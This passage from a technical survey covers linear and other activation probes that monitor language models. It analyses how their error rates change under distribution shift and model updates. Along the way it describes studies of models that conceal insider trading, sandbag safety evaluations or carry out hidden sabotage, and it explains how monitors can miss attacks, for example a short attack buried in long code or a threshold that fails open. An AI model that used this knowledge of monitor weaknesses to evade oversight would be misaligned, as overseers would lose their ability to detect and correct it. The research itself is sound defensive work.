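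McKenzie and colleagues tested their high-stakes probes on a wider range of subjects, training them on prompts written by GPT-4o and evaluating them on six outside datasets. Five were natural, including medical notes and red-teaming prompts, and one was synthetic. Within the training data, a probe trained on one language, length, tone or style did about equally well on the others. Results on the outside datasets were less even. Two of these datasets were held out of development. On one, about mental health, the probes did worse than nearly all the language-model monitors, and the researchers say they do not know why. On the other, made up of red-teaming prompts, the probes beat every monitor but one. Robustness to the variations the designers thought of was therefore a poor guide to robustness elsewhere. The team also discarded test cases whose stakes GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, so real traffic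 would be a further shift, probably to harder cases.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B using simple material, such as contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including ones where the model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that gave 1% false positives on ordinary chat, the probe detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The probes transferred impressively, but the 1% false positive rate is for ordinary chat and need not hold for honest answers about trades or evaluations.

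In the largest study of this kind, *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, mostly simple conversations in which the assistant either does or does not contradict something established earlier. They applied the probes unchanged to AI agents carrying out long tasks in SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which some agents have secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task. After each step, they appended a question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, scored the answers "yes" and "no" separately with the probe, and used the difference between the two scores. On the largest Qwen3.5 model, AUROC reached 0.987. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe flagged 73% of the steps from the start of the sabotage onwards.

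This is strong evidence that a probe trained on artificial conversations can rank the steps of a working agent. It is weaker evidence about sabotage in deployment, because these agents' system prompts described the side task, which could affect their activations. The prompt alone cannot explain the result, since the harmless steps include steps the same agents took before starting the side task. But an agent that decided on sabotage by itself would be a further distribution shift. The researchers also left out eleven private scenarios whose steps were hard to label.

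Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, measured shift more systematically. For nine models, they trained probes on six of seven safety benchmarks at a time and tested them on the seventh. The best single-layer probe had a mean AUROC of 0.941 when all seven benchmarks contributed training data and 0.842 on benchmarks it had not seen. The held-out results ranged from 0.975 on XSTest, which pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones that resemble them, to 0.751 on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations.

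They also compared ways of fitting the direction w. For each layer, they measured separation as the gap between the average scores of safe and unsafe prompts, divided by the spread within each class. Directions fitted by logistic regression started with a separation of 2.7 but kept only 43% of it on the unseen benchmark. Directions based on class averages started at just 1.0 and lost nothing. On the three hardest benchmarks, the class-average directions were slightly ahead, at 0.95 compared with 0.85. Logistic regression seems to get much of its separation from features specific to the training benchmarks, so a team that expects a large shift has some reason to prefer class averages, even though the method is cruder.

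### Good rankings and held error rates

Most of these results are either AUROCs or detection rates at a threshold chosen on the test data. An operator has to choose the threshold beforehand, and a shift can make the error rates at that threshold much worse even if it leaves the ranking of inputs intact.

The earlier probe, with normally distributed scores two standard deviations apart, detects 37% of harmful prompts at 1% false positives. If a new format raises every score by one standard deviation, AUROC stays at 0.92, but at the same threshold the false-positive rate rises to 9% and the detection rate to 75%. If the format instead lowers every score by the same amount, the false-positive rate falls to 0.04% and the detection rate to 9%.

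AUROC was also a poor guide to detection at a low false-positive rate on BashArena, a benchmark of system-administration tasks. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared one of their probes with a text monitor built on Claude Haiku 5.5. The probe's AUROC was 0.980 and the text monitor's was 0.976, but at a 1% false-positive rate the probe flagged 73% of the sabotage steps and the text monitor flagged 35%.

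In their sabotage experiments, they set each threshold on the same steps they used for the test, so the results do not show whether a threshold would carry over to new inputs. In two other experiments, they set the threshold so that 5% of honest transcripts from the training collection would raise an alarm, then applied it to new kinds of lies.

In one experiment, a hint led models to give an answer they did not believe, and the models then denied that the hint had mattered. On seven of the nine models, a probe built as a small transformer had false-positive rates of 0% to 7%, close to the target, and detected 53% to 97% of the lies. On the two smallest models, this probe and a similarly complex one had false-positive rates of 20% to 97%.

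The other experiment used politically sensitive questions on which Chinese models often make false statements. On Kimi K3, the most complex probes caught every deceptive answer without a false alarm, while an ensemble of linear probes caught 17%. Yet all the probes ranked the answers almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.98. The AUROCs and detection rates are not exactly comparable, because the AUROCs compare two possible replies to a follow-up question, while the threshold applies to the score for one reply. Still, an operator who saw only the AUROC would have had little reason to expect the linear ensemble to catch so few deceptive answers.

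### What can change

Which guarantees survive depends on what has changed. Let x be an input and y its correct label.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps its label. For example, users start sending longer prompts, but a request for malware is still harmful. Both error rates can change, because the probe may do worse on the inputs that have become more common.

Under label shift, the share of prompts that are harmful changes, but the distribution of prompts within the harmful and harmless groups does not. The false-positive and miss rates therefore stay the same, but the overall risk and the share of alarms that are genuine change. With a 1% false-positive rate and 90% detection, about 8% of alarms are genuine if one prompt in a thousand is harmful, and about 48% if one in a hundred is. Pure label shift is probably rare in misuse monitoring, since a rise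 in attacks often comes with a new method of attack.

The meaning of the label can also change. A developer might decide that a question about a published vulnerability, previously acceptable, should now raise an alarm. This changes the probe's errors without changing the inputs, so no analysis of unlabelled inputs can detect it. The benchmarks that Sim and Park used define harm differently, so part of the drop they measured may reflect disagreement about labels.

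Covariate shift in the text also need not be covariate shift in the activations. A mean linear probe receives one average activation per prompt, and for a long prompt of code with a short attack inside, that average is almost the same as for the code alone. In ordinary traffic, such an activation nearly always comes from a harmless prompt. If long attacks become common, it often comes from a harmful one, even though no text has changed its label. The probability of harm given the activation has therefore changed, so a theorem about covariate shift that treats activations as the inputs would not apply.

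### Bounds from the distance between distributions

Let P be the distribution the certificate holds for and Q the distribution in deployment, and let r_P and r_Q be the probe's error rates under them. For a bound on the miss rate, P and Q should include only harmful cases. Suppose each input has the same label under both distributions. There are three standard ways to bound r_Q.

The first bound is familiar from synthetic data: an error rate can differ by no more than the largest difference in the probability of any event. That largest difference is the total variation distance TV(P, Q), so

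r_Q ≤ r_P + TV(P, Q).

With a distance of 0.05, a miss rate of 1% can rise to at most 6%.

The second bound limits how much more common any input can become. If no input is more than B times as likely under Q as under P, one can add up the probabilities of all the inputs that the probe misses. Each is at most B times what it was, so the total is too:

r_Q ≤ B × r_P.

The third uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average under Q of ln(Q(x)/P(x)), measured in nats. If we sort all inputs into two groups, those the probe misses and those it catches, we discard information, which can only reduce the divergence. Therefore

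kl(r_Q‖r_P) ≤ KL(Q‖P),

where kl is the function for two error rates that appeared in the certificates of Lamb and colleagues. The bound is the largest r_Q that satisfies the inequality. For a miss rate of 1% and a divergence of 0.1 nats, it is 8%. This worst case can actually occur: Q has to make every missed input about eight times as likely and every other input about 7% less likely. A divergence of 0.1 nats is not especially large. A coin that lands heads 72% of the time is that far from a fair one.

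Which bound is useful depends on the shift. In the table, the probe misses 1% of harmful prompts under P. The last column gives the highest possible miss rate if one knows exactly what changed.

| Change among harmful prompts | Total variation bound | Density-ratio bound | KL bound | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of them become 1.5 times as common, the other half 0.5 times | 26% | 1.5% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
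| Enciphered requests grow from 0.1% to 10% | 10.9% | vacuous | 18% | 10.8% |
| Requests of a new kind, with probability 0 before, make up 10% | 11% | none | none | 10.9% |

The density-ratio bound works best when many inputs become slightly more common. It is useless when a rare kind of input becomes a hundred times as common, but the total variation bound works almost perfectly in that case. If the new inputs include a kind that had zero probability under P, the density ratio and the KL divergence are both infinite.

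In practice r_P is also uncertain, so the team has to apply these formulas to its certified upper bound on r_P. If a test on 100 harmful prompts finds no misses, that bound is 3.0%, and a divergence of 0.1 nats raises the bound to 13%.

The distances are harder to obtain. Two samples of long prompts may have no text in common, so counting how often each prompt occurs gives no estimate of total variation or of B. Methods for estimating density ratios need their own assumptions. Without an estimate of the distances, these formulas are useful only for hypothetical questions, such as how large a shift the certificate could tolerate.

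### Bounds from disagreement between classifiers

Total variation covers every possible event, including ones unrelated to linear probes. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) uses a distance that depends on the class of classifiers. This distance, the discrepancy, is the largest difference between how often two classifiers disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q, over all pairs in the class. It involves no labels, so one can estimate it from unlabelled prompts.

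For every classifier h in the class,

r_Q(h) ≤ r_P(h) + discrepancy + λ,

where λ is the lowest sum of the two error rates, under P and under Q, that any single classifier in the class can achieve. The proof is short. Let g be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. If h is wrong under Q, either g is wrong too or h and g disagree. So r_Q(h) is at most r_Q(g) plus the rate at which h and g disagree under Q.
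2. By definition, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement under P plus the discrepancy.
3. If h and g disagree under P, one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most r_P(h) + r_P(g).

Adding these up gives the bound, since r_P(g) + r_Q(g) = λ. If the probe's error rate is 2% under P, the discrepancy is 5% and λ is 3%, the error rate in deployment is at most 10%.

#### Why the discrepancy is usually close to 1

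The bound is vacuous if some linear probe flags nearly all deployment prompts and almost none of the certification prompts. The class of linear probes includes one that never raises an alarm, and any other probe disagrees with it on exactly the prompts that the other probe flags. The two probes would therefore disagree on nearly all deployment prompts and almost no certification prompts, which puts the discrepancy close to 1. With thousands of dimensions, a probe that separates the two sources this well often exists, because activations contain information about language, length, format and subject, and one consistent difference is enough for a linear classifier to tell the sources apart.

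A large discrepancy between certification and deployment prompts need not make the monitor less accurate. If the certification prompts were all in English and the deployment prompts are all in German, the discrepancy could be 1, but a probe that puts no weight on the directions that encode language might do equally well on both. The bound doesn't reflect this because it allows for the worst pair of classifiers in the class, including ones nobody would deploy.

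Estimating the discrepancy from samples weakens the guarantee further. By Cover's count, a linear probe with 4,097 weights can perfectly separate 2,000 certification prompts from 2,000 deployment prompts, even if both sets came from the same distribution. The finite-sample version of the theorem adds a term for this overfitting. For a probe of this size, that term alone needs about two million unlabelled prompts from each distribution to fall below 1.

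If the team restricts the probe to 20 coordinates, the smaller class helps because it has far fewer ways to tell the two sources apart. But it is also less likely to contain a probe that does well on both, so λ may rise.

#### Why nobody can measure λ without labels

λ includes an error rate under Q, and calculating it requires correct labels for deployment prompts. A team that has such labels doesn't need the theorem. It can test its own probe on them and compute an exact binomial bound, which is easier than finding the best of all possible probes.

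The Gemini results show what λ means in practice. An attention probe trained partly on long prompts missed 1.3% of long attacks and 9.4% of short ones, so one probe of this type can handle both lengths about as well as any probe in that study. The same type of probe trained without long prompts missed 88% of long attacks and 10% of short ones. Because the two probes behave almost identically on short prompts, researchers could identify the better one only by making labelled long prompts.

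### Why unlabelled inputs are not enough

No method can guarantee that a probe will adapt successfully using unlabelled deployment prompts alone, even though these are plentiful. Suppose that a share s of deployment prompts are of a kind that the labelled data does not cover. Two worlds could then have the same labelled data and the same deployment prompts, with all the uncovered prompts harmful in one world and harmless in the other.

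The team sees the same data in both worlds, so any method produces the same probe in both. On each uncovered prompt, that probe is right in one world and wrong in the other. In at least one of the worlds, it is wrong on half or more of the uncovered prompts, which adds at least s/2 to its risk. Better algorithms or more unlabelled prompts would not lower this bound.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that neither a small discrepancy nor a small λ is enough without the other for a guarantee to carry over. This is true even under covariate shift, when every input keeps its label, so assuming that labels stay the same helps much less than it seems to.

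Complete coverage doesn't guarantee success either. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) gives an example roughly like this one. There are a trillion possible prompts, half of them harmful in no recognisable pattern, and the labelled sample is drawn equally from all of them. Deployment includes either only the harmful half or only the harmless half. The team must choose between a monitor that always raises an alarm and one that never does. One of the two will be perfect, and labelling a single deployment prompt would show which. Without that label, the team needs a deployment prompt that also appears in its labelled sample. With 100,000 labelled prompts and 100,000 unlabelled deployment prompts, the chance of a match is about 1%.

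No prompt in this example is more than twice as likely in deployment as in the labelled data, so the density-ratio bound applies with B = 2. Both monitors have an error rate of 50% on the labelled data, so the bound allows error rates of up to 100% in deployment. The bound is useful for a probe that already works well, but it does not help a team choose among probes that do equally badly.

These are worst cases, and real probes often transfer much better. But a team cannot deduce from unlabelled prompts that a probe will transfer well without assuming something about how the old and new labels are related. Even a few labels help in practice. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes with only 32 labelled examples from the new setting. Certifying a low error rate takes more examples. If a team kept those 32 for testing and the probe made no errors on them, its error rate could still be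 as high as 9% at 95% confidence.

### Preparing for a set of distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation can be used when Q is unknown. The team specifies a set of possible deployment distributions, often all those within some distance ρ (the radius) of P, and trains or certifies the probe for the distribution in the set on which it performs worst. The certificate then holds for every distribution in the set.

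With a KL radius, the bound given earlier already provides the worst case. For a miss rate of 1%, the result depends heavily on the radius:

| KL radius, in nats | Worst-case miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 1 | 36% |

The worst-case error rate always rises with the ordinary error rate, so the probe with the lowest ordinary rate also has the lowest worst-case rate for any given radius. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove this for a broad family of distances in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*. Robust optimisation of this kind can change the training loss, but if the aim is a low error rate, it gives no reason to choose a different probe and mainly provides a more cautious certificate.

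The weak point is that someone has to choose the radius. Measuring how much traffic has varied from month to month and adding a safety margin may work for gradual changes in subject or language, but past variation doesn't show how far a new kind of misuse will shift the traffic. If enciphered requests grow from 0.1% of harmful prompts to 10%, the divergence is 0.37 nats, which could easily exceed anything in the past data. If there were no enciphered requests before, the divergence is infinite and no finite radius covers it.

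A total variation radius allows for new kinds of input. If these new kinds make up a share s of harmful prompts and the probe misses all of them, the miss rate rises by at most s. But the team must guess s, which may be small when a new method first appears and close to 1 once people learn that it works. Other sets limit how far inputs can move in activation space, so they cover unseen inputs only if those are near familiar ones. A short attack inside a million tokens of code may be far from every harmful example in the training data. The Gemini team's mean linear probe could hardly distinguish such an input from the code alone.

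If the team can list the kinds of input, it can avoid choosing a radius by certifying the miss rate separately for each kind, such as short attacks, long attacks and multi-turn attacks. As long as the distribution within each kind doesn't change, the miss rate for any mixture is at most the highest of the separate rates. With five kinds and 95% confidence overall, certifying a miss rate of at most 1% takes 459 cases of each kind without a miss, compared with 299 for a single kind. The Gemini team's windowed probe would fail this test, because it misses 42% of attacks rewritten as stories, its worst rate among the five kinds of attack. Its miss rate for short attacks is only 8.6%, but the 42% remains relevant if attackers switch from one listed kind to another. When a new kind appears, the team has to collect labelled examples of it and extend the list.

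## Does a guarantee survive an update of the model?

The shifts discussed so far changed the prompts but not the model. Developers also update deployed models by fine-tuning them, compressing them or replacing them with a new release. A probe trained on the old model then receives different activations for the same prompts.

The old certificate no longer applies after an update to the model, because the update changes the distribution of activations, which are the probe's inputs. We can also treat the model and probe together as the classifier. The prompts then still come from the same distribution, but the classifier is new and untested. This second description suggests retesting the combination by running stored test prompts through the new model.

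Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues propose in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning largely preserves a model's features but changes when and how strongly they are active. If so, a probe might still rank prompts well after an update even though all its scores have changed.

### What a small movement of the scores does

Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the operator sets the threshold 2.33 above the mean, for a false-positive rate of 1%. If an update raises every harmless prompt's score by 0.5, the threshold is only 1.83 above the new mean and the false-positive rate is 3.4%. If the scores rise by 1, the rate is 9.2%. AUROC does not change if harmful prompts' scores rise by the same amount, just as it does not change when a new prompt format moves every score equally.

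The relative effect is larger for stricter thresholds:

| Intended false-positive rate | After a rise of 0.5 standard deviations | After a rise of 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 26% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

An update can also change the spread of the scores. If the intended false-positive rate is 1% and the average score rises by half a standard deviation, the actual rate is 6.4% when the spread grows by 20%. When the spread shrinks by 30%, the rate falls to 0.5%, even though the average score has risen.

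### How often updates spoil the ranking

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes detected harmful prompts, high-stakes prompts, and personal information, and distinguished requests that a model should refuse from safe requests that resemble them. Duan froze the probes and applied them to updated versions of the models.

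Duan tested twelve kinds of update. Five used quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run. The other seven used LoRA fine-tuning. Six of these came from testing three adapters, for general instructions, safety and the removal of personal information, both as separate add-ons and merged into the model's weights. The seventh was a safety adapter trained on a quantized model. With six layers and five training subsets, this gave 2,520 comparisons.

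Duan fixed the criteria before the full run. A comparison counted only if the probe's original AUROC was at least 0.75. A probe was stale if its AUROC fell by 0.05 or more, or ended up below 0.70.

| Update | Comparisons | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
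| LoRA on a quantized model | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

These comparisons are far from independent, because they come from only two models and the separate and merged versions of LoRA failed in almost exactly the same cases. The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is probably real, since it appeared in both models, but the percentages are weak evidence of how often probes on other models would fail.

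The change in AUROC also depended on what the probe detects. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons for personal information, but in only 8% for requests that a model should refuse. Even a small fall in AUROC could come with a large loss of detection. For high-stakes prompts, the median change in AUROC was −0.014, but the median detection rate at 1% false positives fell by 12 percentage points.

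The information that the probes needed was usually still there. In a sample of 42 cases, new probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map A that turns each new activation h′ into an estimate of the old one. The frozen probe then computes

s = w·(Ah′) + b.

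A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. In a separate test of 216 cases, 105 needed no repair and the map repaired all of the other 111. Recovering half the loss is a low bar, but the results were often much better. For personal information, AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted to randomly paired activations made the probes worse, so the repair depended on matching each prompt's old and new activations.

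*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) avoids the map by giving probes the angles between a prompt's activation and those of a fixed set of example prompts. After an update, the team runs the examples through the new model and measures the angles again. On fine-tuned and quantized Qwen2.5 models, these probes held up better than standard ones as measured by AUROC. AUROC doesn't test any particular threshold, so an operator would still have to check the one in use.

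### How often a fixed threshold fails

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts, set each probe's threshold for 1% false positives, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to an updated model. They made 18 comparisons using 16 pairs of publicly released models with up to 9 billion parameters. They said a threshold failed closed if the false-positive rate at least doubled, and failed open if the rate fell by half or more.

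Most of the nine comparisons in the first phase went from a base model, trained only to predict text, to a version trained to follow instructions. The threshold failed closed in eight of the nine. The second phase also had nine comparisons, mostly between successive versions of instruction-trained models or successive stages of their training. The threshold failed closed in two of these and open in one.

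The false-positive rate rose most when the instruction-trained version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. If the scores were normally distributed and their spread stayed the same, they would have to rise by about 1.3 standard deviations to produce this increase. Across all 18 comparisons, AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, and no probe was stale by Duan's criteria.

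The table shows six of the 18 comparisons. The ratios are averages over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, so the first ratio is 17.4 instead of 15.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
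| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first stage of instruction training | 5.9 | 71%, 90% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last stage of training | 0.9 | 83%, 81% | 0.987, 0.987 |

When the threshold failed closed, the probe caught more harmful prompts but also raised more false alarms. The Mistral-7B-Instruct update is more worrying because detection fell by half. An operator would see fewer alarms and might well think things had improved.

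Shire and Kim did not predict these counts, and they chose the cutoffs of 2 and 0.5 after seeing the first scores. The two phases also differed in prompt format (raw text or chat), so the results cannot show that the step from base to instruct is the more damaging kind of update. An anonymous October 2026 submission that they discuss did find that step more damaging in two other model families.

Some of the error would have occurred without an update, because a threshold set on 1,000 prompts rarely hits its target exactly. In seven pairs tested on the same dataset, Shire and Kim found that the updated model missed the 1% target by clearly more than the old model did in only two pairs, but in six when the target was 5%. The large failures are therefore well established, but some of the doublings are less certain.

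Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B themselves. After 25 training steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, a typical layer's false-positive rate was off by a factor of about 10. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, it was off by a factor of about 1.6. They had registered a prediction that the safety data would do more damage. They had also registered a prediction that damage would grow with more training, but it was largest after 25 steps. They trained only once on each dataset, always starting from the same base model.

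The difference may come from how far each dataset moved the activations along the probe's direction. In both cases, the average harmless activation moved almost at right angles to that direction, but it moved far enough that even a small component along it could matter. In units where each coordinate had a standard deviation of 1 before training, the safety data moved the average about 0.8 to 2.1 units towards the harmful side of the probe. Alpaca moved it 0.05 units or less, in the opposite direction.

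For the same reason, an overall measure of how much the activations changed is a poor guide to whether a probe still works. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, applied probes trained on four base models to later models built from them. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on the dataset used to develop the probes. However, false positives often rose at the probes' default threshold. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

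### Estimating the new false-positive rate

The normal example suggests that the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores might be enough to explain the new false-positive rate. To test this, Shire and Kim took each old score x and moved it to

x̃ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀)σ₁/σ₀,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the old mean and standard deviation, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the new ones. They then counted how many of the moved scores reached the old threshold. This two-moment model keeps the shape of the old distribution, so it does not assume that scores are normal.

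Shire and Kim committed this model's predictions to their own repository before computing any test scores for the second phase. The model was right, meaning within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in the false-positive rate, in 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and layer. But in 41 of the 63, the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, so always predicting no change would have been right 65% of the time. The 22 combinations with larger changes are a better test. The model was right in 17 of them, and a version that used only the mean was right in 9.

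The two-moment model explains a change after the fact, because it uses the new scores of the same prompts on which the false-positive rate is measured. Shire and Kim propose a check for operators that needs only the harmless prompts already used to set the threshold. It compares the prompts' scores under the old and new models and estimates both false-positive rates, assuming the scores are normally distributed. For example, suppose the mean rises from 0 to 0.6 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.1. A threshold at 2.33 is then (2.33 − 0.6)/1.1 = 1.57 standard deviations above the new mean, which gives a false-positive rate of 5.8%. The check raises an alarm if the estimated rate has at least doubled or at least halved.

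They compared this check with three others on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase:

| Check | Failed thresholds it caught | Other thresholds it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Duan's AUROC criteria | 2% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 92% | 90% |
| Direct count of alarms on the stored prompts | 94% | 89% |
| Test for any change in the distribution of scores | 97% | 54% |

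Shire and Kim report the figures for their own check as descriptive, not as the result of a registered prediction. The estimate and the direct count do about equally well. The estimate uses all the stored scores, while a count at a 1% threshold depends on about ten prompts in a thousand. But the count is the better basis for a certificate because it does not assume that scores are normally distributed. The last test in the table, a general shift alarm, flagged nearly half of the thresholds that were still working.

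### Recertifying after an update

Once the update is final, the team can run stored harmless prompts through the new model and choose a new threshold with the high-probability rule for calibration. With 1,000 prompts, the rule again allows four alarms for a limit of 1% at 95% confidence. This requires no new labels or harmful prompts. To keep the old threshold and certify its new false-positive rate, the team needs harmless prompts that it did not use to set that threshold.

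The repair requires that the stored prompts still represent the harmless prompts in deployment, that the update did not train on them, and that nobody has contaminated the reference set. The second condition is easy to break by accident. Shire and Kim removed fine-tuning examples whose opening prompt matched one of their stored prompts, but later found 763 stored prompts elsewhere in one dataset's conversations.

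Shire and Kim used a simpler rule that lets up to 1% of the stored prompts raise an alarm. In the nine first-phase comparisons, it brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. These are averages over many random divisions of the data, and an operator who calibrates only once could be much further off. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a useful planning rule. To estimate a false-positive rate p to within a fraction r of its value, with roughly 95% confidence, a team needs about

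n = 4/(r²p)

harmless cases. Estimating a rate of 1% to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 cases, and a rate of 0.1% takes 64,000. With 1,000 cases, a rate of 1% is uncertain by about 63% of its value in either direction.

Berlin, who works on security products at Cisco, recalibrates scores across the whole range of thresholds at every release, so that a score of 0.5 always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Customers therefore don't have to change their rules when the model changes. In a test on credit card fraud with about 60,000 harmless cases for calibration, the false-positive rates were within 2.3% of their intended values for targets from 10% down to 0.1%. The method estimates these rates but does not give a high-probability upper bound on them.

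A team that updates often also has to divide δ among its certificates. To be 95% confident that ten successive certificates all hold, it can allow each one a 0.5% chance of failure. With 1,000 stored prompts, the rule then permits two alarms instead of four, which lowers detection somewhat.

#### The miss rate

Scores on harmless prompts are not enough to recertify the miss rate. Two updated models could produce identical scores on every harmless prompt but different scores on harmful ones. For example, if scores are normally distributed and the false positive rate is 1%, the probe detects 37% of harmful prompts when the class averages are two standard deviations apart, but only 9% when they are one standard deviation apart. The harmless scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them can determine which detection rate applies.

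After the Mistral-7B update, resetting the threshold restored the false-positive rate, but detection was lower than before the update, at 35% instead of 40% on one dataset and 63% instead of 71% on another. In the other first-phase comparisons, detection stayed close to its old level or rose.

To certify the new miss rate, the team has to run harmful prompts through the updated model and apply the exact binomial bound. The team can reuse stored prompts if the labels describe the prompts themselves, such as whether they request malware, because updating the model doesn't change those labels. If the labels describe the model's behavior, such as whether it lied or refused, they may no longer be correct, so the team has to collect and label new responses.

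After realigning the activations, a team still has to measure the probe's false-positive rate and probably reset its threshold. Shire and Kim tested two versions of Duan's repair in 27 cases, nine of which were their own fine-tunes. Both versions kept AUROC high, but the false-positive rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with a general linear map, and in 13 with a map limited to rotations and reflections.

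### Numerical differences between runs

Even without an update, a model can produce slightly different activations for the same prompt. Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. That order can depend on the batch size, the number of prompts the server processes together. The number format also affects the rounding.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how batch size and number format affect probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified the sentiment of film reviews and detected spam. When they read the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of their classifications changed between runs, and accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points.

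The effect was larger for text the model generated. A tiny numerical difference can change which token the model chooses, and the rest of the text may then differ. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts changed. The figure was 0.15% where the tokens Khatri recorded were the same in both runs, and 12.9% where they differed. The changes went in both directions about equally often, so they largely cancelled out in overall accuracy. When Khatri used 32-bit numbers and varied only the batch size, none of 201,960 verdicts changed.

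A team can include this effect in a certificate, because the false-positive rate can rise by no more than the share of harmless prompts whose verdict changes. If that share were 0.076%, a certified rate of 1% would become at most 1.08%, a negligible change, but a certified rate of 0.1% could nearly double to 0.18%. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive than these, because they work on harder cases and at low false-positive rates. A team whose probe reads generated text can avoid most of the problem by calibrating on outputs from the serving set-up it will use in deployment, so that the calibration data already contains this variation.

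## Can a monitor detect shift and correct for it?

After updating a model, a team can rerun its stored prompts and reset the threshold. A change in what users send is harder, because nobody announces it and the stored prompts no longer represent the traffic. Statisticians have developed four main responses: reweighting old examples, continuously testing the traffic for a change, moving the threshold after each error, and declining to judge unfamiliar inputs. All four come with theorems, but most of the theorems require something a probe's operator usually lacks, such as labels for prompts that raised no alarm.

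### Reweighting old examples

Let P be the distribution of the calibration prompts and Q the distribution in deployment. The importance weight of a prompt x is w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), or how many times more common x has become. If each prompt keeps its label, the error rate in deployment is a weighted average over the old distribution:

r_Q = average under P of w(x) × error(x), where error(x) is 1 if the probe is wrong and 0 if it is right.

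The estimate can depend on very few examples. Suppose again that enciphered requests grow from 0.1% of harmful prompts to 10%. Each enciphered prompt gets a weight of 100 and every other prompt a weight of 0.9. A sample of 1,000 harmful prompts contains one enciphered request on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. A common measure of the loss of precision is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is about 92 when the sample contains one enciphered request.

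Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, built such weights into conformal calibration. For a limit α on the false-positive rate, their method works as follows:

1. Give each harmless calibration prompt its weight, and give the new prompt its own weight w(x).
2. Divide every weight by the total.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which the new prompt and the calibration prompts that would raise an alarm together hold at most a share α of the weight.

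With equal weights, this is the rule (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α from conformal risk control. By the theorem, a harmless prompt from Q raises an alarm with probability at most α, averaged over calibration sets. The theorem assumes that the weights are correct and that anything possible under Q was also possible under P.

Under this rule, if the new prompt alone holds more than α of the total weight, no threshold qualifies and the monitor raises no alarm. With 1,000 calibration prompts and α = 1%, this happens for any prompt that has become more than about ten times as common since calibration.

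Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables. They created a shift by resampling the data with known weights. The prediction intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. They did so 82.2% of the time without weights and 90.8% with them, though the results varied more from trial to trial than they had without a shift.

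#### Estimating the weights

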